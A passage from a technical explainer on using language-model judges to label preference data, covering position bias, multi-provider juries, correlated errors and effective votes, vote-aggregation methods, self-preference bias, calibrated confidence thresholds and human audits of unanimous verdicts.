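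This is a good argument about ranking, where each text takes part in many comparisons and errors on close pairs largely average out. It applies less well to training labels, because a preference pipeline may compare two drafts just once, and many of its pairs will be close. Indecision also doesn't explain the direction of the changes. An undecided judge should favour each slot about equally often, but when GPT-5.4-mini's two verdicts conflicted, they favoured the first slot 97% of the time on the readability texts and only 3% of the time on the essays. Brocai and Becker are right that such a pair amounts to a tie if the developer asks in both orders. But a developer who asks once, in a fixed order, will record a win for whichever source had the favoured slot.

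### Repeating the question is a different test

Asking the same question again, with the answers in the same order, measures only random variation. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every repeat but choose the other answer after every swap. Qwen 3 8B comes closest to this in the table above, with the highest agreement between repeats and the most verdicts changed by swapping on MT-Bench.

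*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) separates random variation from the effect of order for one judge on comparisons from political science. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, while swapping the order changed it 8.8% of the time in one study and 8.5% in another. Most of the instability therefore came from the order, which a developer would have missed by only repeating the question.

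Banerjee and colleagues combined the two tests by shuffling the order across their 32 votes per pair. If the order alone decided a pair, its votes would split close to 16–16 and the majority label would be nearly random. That can't have happened often, because the votes on most pairs were far from even. When a result is close, the developer can tell whether it came from the order or from random variation only by recording the order used for each vote.

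### What the swap costs

Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. The added cost is often minor. Feng and colleagues put the cost of 19,500 judgements, covering every pair in both orders, at under $7 with a cheap commercial model. With expensive judges or millions of pairs, the extra calls could be better used to label more pairs. In the invented case, the same 2,000 calls could judge 2,000 pairs once each, in random order. At the same rates, about 1,400 of those labels would reflect a preference that holds in both orders, and 600 would be random. Asking in both orders yields only 700 consistent labels, but it lets the developer identify the other 300 pairs and set them aside.

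Dropping those 300 pairs changes what the policy learns from. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pairs were easy and 500 close, and the judge was consistent on 90% of the easy pairs and 50% of the close ones. That leaves 450 easy pairs and 250 close ones, so the easy share rises from 50% to 64%. The policy still gets plenty of examples of a polite reply beating a rude one, but fewer in which a small difference in wording matters. Counting inconsistent pairs as ties has the same effect if the training method can't use ties. Escalation keeps the close pairs but adds the cost of reviewers.

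Developers can also try to reduce the bias in the judge itself. Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge on examples with the answers in different orders, so that it would learn to ignore position. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) examined openly available models and found that a small group of attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, accounted for much of the position bias. Switching off those heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. This is promising but only a partial fix, and it requires access to the model's internals, which developers usually don't have for commercial judges.

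### Preferences that survive the swap

The swap test doesn't detect biases toward features of the answer itself, such as its length. A judge that prefers longer answers will choose the longer one whether it comes first or second.

Mukherjee and Sitaram show that removing position bias can lower accuracy. Averaging the two orders raised the mean accuracy of 50 judges across eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5%, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which is designed so that the worse answer looks more attractive. Position bias had sometimes led the judges to choose the shorter answer, which happened to be right. Without that bias, their preference for length led them to choose the longer, wrong answer more often.

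In the kettle case, a judge biased towards long, warm answers will choose Answer B in both orders, so the swap test will classify the wrong label as reliable.

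## Combining judges from several providers into a jury

If a judge that keeps choosing the long, warm answer is just unusual, the shop's developer can show the kettle pair to judges from other companies, which should outvote it. This use of juries goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), that paper's panel of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's own test of nine newer judges is much less encouraging, because the judges were often wrong about the same items.

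### Ways to combine the verdicts

The simplest rule is a majority vote. If two of three judges choose Answer A, the label is A, and an odd number of judges prevents ties. If the judges give scores, the developer can instead average them and pick the answer with the higher mean. These rules can disagree, as in this invented example with scores out of 10:

| Judge | Score for A | Score for B | Vote |
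|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | A |
| Second | 7 | 6 | A |
| Third | 2 | 9 | B |
| Combined | Mean 5.0 | Mean 6.7 | A wins 2–1 |

A wins by majority vote, but B has the higher mean score because the third judge's scores are much further apart. Choosing B makes sense if a wide gap indicates a large difference in quality, but not if the third judge scores every pair that way. Some judges do spread their scores more widely than others. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four judges rated seven AI customer-service agents out of 5 on how they handled complaints. GPT-5's scores for a single agent had a standard deviation of between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with between 0.69 and 1.09 for Llama 3.3 70B. Developers can even out the judges' influence by converting each judge's scores into standard deviations from that judge's own average.

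A developer with gold labels for some pairs can also give the more accurate judges more weight. If a judge is right with probability p, the usual weight is log(p/(1 − p)). If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, their weights are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the first judge outvotes the other two. When it picks A and they pick B, A is the better answer with probability 0.8 if the judges' errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that no rule can beat a correctly weighted vote when errors are independent.

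Often there are no gold labels. A method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the judges' accuracy and the correct labels together. Here is how it could work on pairs with one longer and one shorter answer:

1. For each pair, take the share of judges that chose the longer answer as a first estimate of the probability that it is better. If four of five chose it, the estimate is 0.8.
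2. Treat these estimates as provisional labels and calculate each judge's error rates. One judge might choose the longer answer in 90% of the pairs where it is probably better and in 40% of the pairs where it is probably worse.
3. Recalculate the probability for each pair. Start from how often the longer answer wins overall, then adjust for each vote. A vote for the longer answer from the judge in step 2 multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A vote for the shorter answer divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6, because that judge rarely rejects a longer answer that is better.
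4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method can correct for one judge's preference for longer answers, because comparing its votes with the other judges' exposes the bias. But if most of the judges share that preference, the first estimates of which answer is better will also favour longer answers. A judge that correctly picks the shorter answer will then look inaccurate, and its votes will count for less.

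Step 3 also assumes that the judges make their errors independently. If two judges always vote alike, the method counts the same evidence twice. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed an example with three judges in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label with near certainty, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge.

A developer can also train a small model to combine the judges' scores. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, with ten judges each scoring one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. They trained the combination to predict the score given by a simulated reader, a language model playing one of 14 characters, such as a child or a CEO. The best learned combination explained 57.8% of the variation in those scores, compared with 49.8% for the plain mean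 and 35.3% for the best single judge.

The single judge was at a disadvantage here because it assessed only one quality. The judges differed in their rubrics rather than their providers. A language model also supplied the target scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts what people prefer. When the researchers distorted the judges' scores, the learned combination was much more robust than the plain mean. When they distorted the target scores in a consistent direction, the learned combination's accuracy fell considerably. A learned combination can therefore correct a judge's bias only if its training labels are free of that bias.

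### What Condorcet's theorem requires

The argument for adding more judges rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers and an odd number k of voters, each with the same probability p of being right. If p is above one half and the voters make their errors independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. Its accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The probability that the majority is right is

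$$P_k = \sum_{m=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{m} p^m (1-p)^{k-m}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly m voters are right. If each judge is right 68% of the time, a jury of three is right about 76% of the time and a jury of nine about 87%.

Judges are independent here if, once we know which answer is better, a mistake by one doesn't make another more likely to make the same mistake. Two independent judges can still agree very often because both are usually right.

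If p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate. On pairs like the kettle one, judges that favour generous answers might each be right only 30% of the time. A majority of nine such judges would be right about 10% of the time, even if their errors were fully independent. A jury can therefore improve the labels for most customer messages while making those for late refunds worse.

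*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET group at the National University of Singapore, reports that AI judges correctly accepted over 96% of good outputs but caught fewer than 25% of bad ones, and that majority voting helped only marginally. If five judges each independently catch 25% of bad outputs, a majority vote will catch only about 10%.

AICET proposes a minority veto instead, in which a few objections are enough to reject an output. With the same five judges, rejecting an output after a single objection would catch 76% of the bad ones. If each judge wrongly objects to 4% of the good ones, this rule would also reject about 18% of them. A shop that can easily generate more drafts may accept losing some good answers to avoid false promises.

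### Counting effective votes

A jury of nine judges supplies nine votes' worth of information if the judges are independent, but only one vote's worth if they are identical copies of a judge that never varies. Real juries usually fall somewhere in between. To measure where a jury falls, a developer can mark each verdict as right (0) or wrong (1) and calculate the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. Two judges that are each wrong 32% of the time would both be wrong on about 10% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 19% if their errors had a correlation of 0.391, the average that Kohli found in one test.

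Averaging reduces only part of this error. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and the average correlation is φ̄, the variance of the average error of k judges is

$$\sigma^2\left(\bar{\phi} + \frac{1-\bar{\phi}}{k}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the developer adds judges, but the first doesn't. An average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, a formula that Kohli took from survey statistics:

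$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

For three judges, this is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.391), or 1.68. The table shows how little further judges add at the same correlation.

| Judges | Effective votes | Calls per pair, asking in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 10 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 18 |
| No limit | 2.56 | No limit |

A jury of nine judges costs three times as much as a jury of three and adds half an effective vote. Lowering the correlation between judges helps much more. At a correlation of 0.20, nine judges would supply about 3.5 effective votes, more than any number of judges could supply at 0.391.

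Kohli measured the jury's accuracy separately from its effective number of votes, because how often the majority is right also depends on how accurate the judges are and which items they get wrong.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. OpenAI and Meta each supplied two, and Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek each supplied one. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli then repeated the test on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, with the order of the answers randomised.

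| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the jury's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of an independent jury | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy with Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy with weights by past accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

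The predictions come from simulated judges that have the real judges' error patterns but make their errors independently. On MNLI, the predicted accuracy is 94.0%, higher than the 87% in the earlier calculation, largely because MNLI has three possible labels and the wrong votes can split between two of them. The real jury got 72.0% of items right, two more out of 1,000 than the best single judge. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

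All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the jury was right only 63.1% of the time. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that a verdict is right, and escalating split votes would catch many errors, but it would miss the 29 unanimous verdicts that were wrong. Kohli calculates that if the judges were independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong, compared with the observed 9.1%.

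On the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the mistaken verdicts came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items. This is the same type of problem as a shared preference for warm answers, and adding a judge with the same tendency would not fix it.

Changing how the votes were combined barely helped. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a simple majority on MNLI and slightly better on AlphaNLI. Weighting the judges by accuracy gained at most 0.2 points, even though Kohli used gold labels to set the weights. Kohli also tried weights designed to reduce correlated errors. On RewardBench, these closed about a fifth of the gap between the jury's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent, but on AlphaNLI they did worse than a simple majority.

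### How far the nine-judge result applies

Three of Kohli's four tasks don't involve preferences. Their questions are also deliberately ambiguous, because the datasets exist to study human disagreement. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had at least 80% agreement among annotators. Suppose 45 people label an item "neutral", 40 label it "contradiction" and 15 label it "entailment". If all nine judges choose "contradiction", they have made nine correlated errors by Kohli's measure, but many people would accept their answer.

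Ambiguity doesn't fully explain why the judges' errors are correlated. On the 179 clearer items, the judges still supplied only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves the effect of difficulty, as far as human disagreement measures it, but removes any other connection between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell to 0.060, which corresponds to about six effective votes instead of two.

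RewardBench is closer to preference labelling and has more definite answers, so its figure of 1.99 effective votes is the most relevant to the shop. But all nine judges favoured the first answer on that test, so position bias may account for some of their shared errors. Showing the judges each pair of answers in both orders would have shown how many.

The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to the jury. Kohli found the best judge by checking all nine against the gold labels, which a developer without such labels can't do. On MNLI, the jury scored 72.0%, clearly above the 67.5% that a developer would get on average by picking one of the nine judges at random. The best judge also changed between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI with 84.2% but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, so a developer who chose it for its SNLI result would have done worse on MNLI than with the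 jury.

This also explains how the 2024 jury paper and Kohli's results can both be right. According to Kohli, the earlier work compared juries with the average judge, which a jury usually beats. A shop with a few hundred reliable labels for its own customer messages should test the judges individually, because one of them may beat the jury at a ninth of the cost. A shop without labels is safer with a small jury.

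### Judges that favour their relatives

A jury drawn from several providers also limits the influence of a judge that favours its own answers or those of related models. A judge from a strong model family may choose that family's answers because they are better, so researchers measuring this preference have to separate it from answer quality.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of openly available models. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, giving 9,312 verdicts. Each family's answers came from a different model than its judge, so no judge assessed its own answers. The researchers asked whether a family's answers won more often with the judge from that family than with the other three judges.

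| Family of the answer | Support from the related judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The Yi results show why the comparison between judges matters. The Yi judge chose Yi answers about half the time, which looks neutral, but the other judges chose those answers only 42.1% of the time. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, rated Yi as almost unbiased and Qwen as strongly biased. That measure mostly reflected the better quality of Qwen's answers.

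Judges may favour related models' answers partly because the wording is familiar. The judges gave each word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave to fragments in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, though they caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference. The models they studied are fairly old, so the size of the effect may differ for newer judges.

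The complaint-handling study by Ng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Relative to the other judges, each of the four judges scored the agent built on its own model most favourably. The advantage ranged from 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5 to 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. All four judges still ranked GPT-5 first and DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, and they broadly agreed on the order of the rest.

But, as with position bias, a preference that hardly affects a ranking can still change individual labels. The study also found that GPT-5's preference for its own answers did not extend to every model in its family. It marked down GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, by 0.12 standard deviations relative to the other judges.

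Some judges undervalue their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal in quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74.1% of these comparisons, against 43.4% expected from its choices between other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against an expected 42.2%. Two DeepSeek models also differed, with V3.2 favouring its own answers and R1 marking them down. The two models that scored quality may have been biased themselves, but the results vary too widely to assume that every judge favours its own answers.

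Awuni and colleagues also mention preference leakage, a problem named in 2025, which arises when the judge is related to a model that generated the policy's training data. If the shop first trained its assistant to imitate replies written by a large Qwen model, a Qwen judge might favour the assistant's answers even if the assistant is a Llama model.

### Keeping relatives off the jury

If a judge gives every answer from a related model the same small bonus, the bonus cancels when one policy writes both answers, as in the standard process. Family preference therefore matters less there, though it may not disappear, because a related judge could still favour the more typical-sounding draft. The risk is greater when different models write the two answers, such as the policy and a stronger model, because the bonus then always helps the same model.

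Adding unrelated judges weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose two models write equally good answers, and three independent judges would normally choose each model's answer half the time. If one judge is related to the first model and chooses its answer 6.7 percentage points more often, the average in Awuni and colleagues' test, that model wins about 53.4% of the majority votes. Replacing the related judge with an unrelated one brings this back to 50%.

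A sensible rule is to exclude any judge related to a model that wrote one of the answers, or to a model that supplied the writer's training data. With an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, reducing a jury from nine judges to eight lowers the effective number of votes only from 2.18 to 2.14. If a related judge can't be excluded, the developer can at least test whether it favours the related model when the two answers are equally good.

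### What different providers cancel

Using several providers also reduces the effect of individual judges' other quirks, which repeated votes from a single judge can't do. If one judge misreads a rubric or gives unusually extreme scores, the others can outvote it. If some judges favour the response shown first and others the one shown second, their position biases partly offset each other.

A judge's provider is a poor guide to which other judges share its errors. On MNLI, Kohli found an error correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.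 Family made more difference on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.109 higher within families than between them, so a mix of providers may help more with preferences than with the other tasks.

Shared training data and similar designs probably explain some of this overlap. Shared prompts could add to it, though Kohli found almost no change after rewording the prompt. Kohli gave all nine judges the same new wording, so the test doesn't show whether giving different judges different prompts would help. On MNLI, asking all the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the jury's accuracy, to 69.2%.

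Developers should therefore choose judges by their errors on a labelled sample as well as by provider. A slightly weaker judge with different errors can be more useful than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes as the rest of the jury. In Kohli's MNLI test, removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the jury's accuracy by 1.3 points.

### Discounting judges that vote alike

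If a developer can't find more independent judges, the remaining option is to give less credit to those that repeat one another. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which represents connections between pairs of yes-or-no variables. For a choice between A and B, their rule calculates

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ is better} \mid J)}{P(B \text{ is better} \mid J)} = b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk} J_j J_k$$

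J_j is 1 if judge j votes for A and 0 if it votes for B. The constant b₀ reflects how often A is better and the judges' usual voting patterns. The weight a_j measures what judge j's vote contributes, and b_jk adjusts the total when judges j and k both vote for A. If the connections between judges are the same whichever answer is better, the b_jk terms are zero and the formula becomes an ordinary weighted vote whose weights still account for those connections. The method needs no gold labels. Like Dawid-Skene, it alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating the judges' behaviour, but it also estimates how the judges are connected.

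Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives results for ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted majority | Best version of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a retrieved passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Quality of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The new method beat the weighted majority by 7 to 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 9% to 14%. These gains are large, but they come from whichever version of the method did better on each task, and Amazon Science doesn't compare them with the best single judge. The method also needs enough judges and items to estimate the connections reliably.

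Kohli is more pessimistic and argues that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from a jury that supplies about two. That is too strong, because the formula for effective votes describes a plain average, which ignores information that the pattern of agreement can contain. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge is right only half the time. The judges vote alike when one label is correct and much more independently when the other is. No weighted vote could do better than guessing, but with enough judges, the amount of agreement reveals the correct label almost perfectly. It is still unknown whether real preference votes contain such patterns.

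Another method, CARE, tries to separate an answer's quality from irrelevant features that influence several judges at once. Snorkel AI, which develops tools for training data, reports that CARE reduces the error in the combined verdicts by up to 25.15%. Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit as other methods but didn't test it.

If every judge prefers warm answers, a method that uses only their votes can't distinguish the kettle pair from a pair in which the warm answer really is better. CARE can also include ordinary computer programs as judges, and for the shop such a program may be more useful than another language model. It could compare the order date with the 30-day limit and reject any answer that promises a late refund, however friendly the wording. The developer would need to give this program a veto, or at least a protected weight, because a method that learns only from agreement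 might rate it as unreliable for casting the only vote against Answer B.

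## Confidence thresholds and human review

A program can compare dates, but the developer still needs the judges to assess whether an apology sounds sincere or an explanation is clear. The developer then has to decide which verdicts to use as labels, usually by attaching a confidence figure to each and accepting only those above a threshold. The remaining pairs can be dropped or escalated to a human reviewer.

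### Where confidence figures come from

In the kettle case, a developer could get a confidence figure in any of these ways:

- Read the probabilities that the judge gives to its possible replies. If "B" gets 0.92 and "A" gets 0.08, the confidence in B is 0.92.
- Ask the same question 32 times. If the judge chooses B 29 times, the confidence is 0.91.
- Ask the judge to state how certain it is, for example as a percentage.
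- Have the judge score both answers and use the gap. Scores of 9 and 5 suggest more certainty than 7 and 6, but the developer needs labelled examples to turn a gap into a probability.
- Count a jury's votes. If seven of nine judges choose B, the confidence is 0.78.

All of these measure how firmly the judges prefer an answer, which can be very different from how likely they are to be right. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was very consistent when Norman and colleagues repeated a question, but often changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers.

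### Calibration

A judge's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right. Of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should agree with the gold label. Here are invented results for 1,000 of the shop's pairs:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct verdicts | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
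| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

This judge is overconfident in every group. A developer who accepted only the top group would expect about 5% of those labels to be wrong, but 20% are. Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. Here it is 0.115.

The confidence figures are still useful because the judge is right more often when it is more confident. A developer who knows about the gap can treat a confidence of 0.95 as 0.80. By contrast, a judge that reported 0.72 for every verdict would be perfectly calibrated, since 720 of the 1,000 verdicts are correct, but no threshold could separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. The usual measure of that separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence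 than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose a confidence threshold that guarantees a given level of agreement with people. They measure confidence with a new method called simulated annotators. The judge's prompt includes five comparisons labelled by one person, so that the judge imitates that person's preferences. They do this for five people and average the resulting probabilities. If the five runs give B probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the confidence in B is 0.70.

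They compared this figure with simpler ones for GPT-4-turbo, measuring the calibration error on chat answers and on summaries:

| Source of confidence | Error, chat answers | Error, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.196 |
| Certainty stated by the judge | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| Simulated annotators with random labels | 0.113 | 0.079 |
| Simulated annotators with real labels | 0.095 | 0.039 |

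The judge's stated certainty was also almost useless for spotting mistakes on chat answers, with an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.72 for simulated annotators. When the example comparisons were labelled at random, so that they contained no information about anyone's preferences, simulated annotators still achieved about 85% of the improvement in calibration on chat answers and about 75% on summaries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, with a smaller amount from imitating real people.

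To set the threshold, the developer needs a sample of pairs with human labels. Jung and colleagues used 500 in most of their experiments. The developer starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it in steps. At each step, the developer counts how many of the accepted verdicts disagree with the human majority and calculates an upper limit for the true rate, which allows for luck in a small sample. The developer stops lowering the threshold when the limit rises above the target. In this invented example, the target is at most 10% disagreement:

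| Threshold | Accepted pairs | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

The developer would choose 0.90. The observed rate at 0.85 also meets the target, but the true rate could plausibly be too high. For a threshold λ and a tolerated disagreement rate α, the guarantee is

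$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers set δ to 0.1, so up to one calibration sample in ten may produce a threshold that misses the target.

To save money, they applied the method to a chain of judges, each with its own confidence threshold. Mistral-7B, a small open model, judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and if that model's confidence was also too low, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was below its threshold too, the pair got no verdict.

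The researchers tested the chain on 1,000 random divisions of their data into calibration and test sets. With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, it met the target in 90.8% of the tests and gave verdicts on 55.7% of pairs. Simply accepting every GPT-4 verdict with confidence above 0.9 gave verdicts on far more pairs (89.6%), but met the target in only 42.0% of the tests. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit, met it in only 47.5%.

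On real chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the chain met the target in 91.0% of tests and covered 63.2% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the chain's verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every pair alone, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. Simulating five people instead of one raised the chain's coverage by only 2.3 percentage points and more than quadrupled its cost, so a developer could reasonably start with one.

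The guarantee is an average over all accepted pairs, so a judge can meet it and still fail completely on a rare type of message. If late refunds made up 2% of the shop's accepted pairs, the judge could get every one wrong and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also assumes that the human majority is correct. If most of the people who labelled the calibration pairs were charmed by Answer B, the judge would be counted as correct for choosing B.

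### Choosing which pairs to pass on

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar chain with newer models. JEV is a commercial judge that returns a probability for each verdict but no explanation. It costs about four cents per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The chain accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence met a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise sent the pair to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs not used to set the threshold, the chain sent 31% to GPT-6 Astra. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much.

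The savings depend on the task. The chain passed on 25% of pairs from RewardBench but 65% from the harder JudgeBench. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sets of questions with definite answers, it passed on 74%, matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy and saved a quarter of the cost. Li and colleagues used 100 labelled examples from each new set to choose its threshold. Much like Jung and colleagues, they recommend basing the threshold on a cautious confidence limit for accuracy instead of the raw accuracy. In Li's analysis, this cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

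The results also show which biases a threshold catches. Swapping the order of the answers changed 95 of JEV's 1,850 verdicts, and only three of those had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would send nearly all the order-dependent verdicts to the stronger judge. Confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. On such pairs, JEV trailed GPT-6 Astra by 13.5 points, and the AUROC of its confidence was 0.76, compared with 0.84 on pairs written in the same style. In the kettle example, the wrong answer, Answer B, is also the more elaborate one, so a threshold is less likely to catch a mistaken verdict.

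In these experiments, the uncertain pairs went to a stronger model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, apply the same principle during reinforcement learning. A reward model scores most answers, and a more expensive judge handles the uncertain ones. When pairs go to people instead, the ones that benefit most from a human label may not be the ones the judge is uncertain about.

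In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues built MultiPref, a dataset with both human and AI labels. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two experts and two crowdworkers. Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from a given mixture of human and AI labels. A routing procedure then picked the mixture with the best predicted performance.

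Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did better than those trained only on human labels or only on AI labels. The method also worked on three other datasets, where the researchers simulated collecting human labels for selected pairs. Human labels were particularly useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex intentions. A shop could apply the same idea by sending every refund request near the 30-day limit to a person, however confident the judge is. But to learn such rules from data, as Miranda and colleagues did, the shop would first need many pairs with both kinds of label.

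### Auditing unanimous verdicts

If a developer sends people only the pairs on which judges disagree, no one will review the errors that all the judges make. In Kohli's MNLI test, about 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Raising the threshold can't help, because a unanimous vote already has the highest possible confidence.

Adding a jury doesn't reliably correct a judge's confident errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that JEV had made with high confidence and found that the combined verdict of three other language models repeated 82 of them.

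The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the unanimous pairs. If a share e of those labels is wrong, the probability that a sample of n pairs contains at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

With an error rate of 9%, a sample of 32 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the rate were 1%, the sample would need 299 pairs to have the same chance. Finding no errors in 32 pairs is therefore only weak reassurance.

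Estimating the rate takes more pairs than finding a single error. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the required sample is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

For a 9% rate and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives about 350 pairs. Such an audit would cost about $455 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human comparison, which is small for a project with tens of thousands of labels.

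An audit measures the error rate but removes only the errors in the sample. If 9% of 10,000 unanimous pairs are wrong, reviewers who check a random 350 would find about 32 of the 900 wrong labels. The developer should then look for what those 32 have in common. If most of them promise forbidden refunds, the developer can add a criterion to the rubric or a date check, and relabel every similar pair. A random sample may still miss rare problems. If late refunds make up 1% of unanimous pairs, a sample of 350 will contain only three or four on average, so the developer should also draw a separate random sample from that category.

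*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. Its ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, lower than Kohli found on MNLI, yet their votes were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. For mixed human and AI judging, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the items for human labelling at random and tuning the judge on different items. Otherwise the judge's performance on the human-labelled items may overstate its performance on the rest.

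### Checking a judge against people

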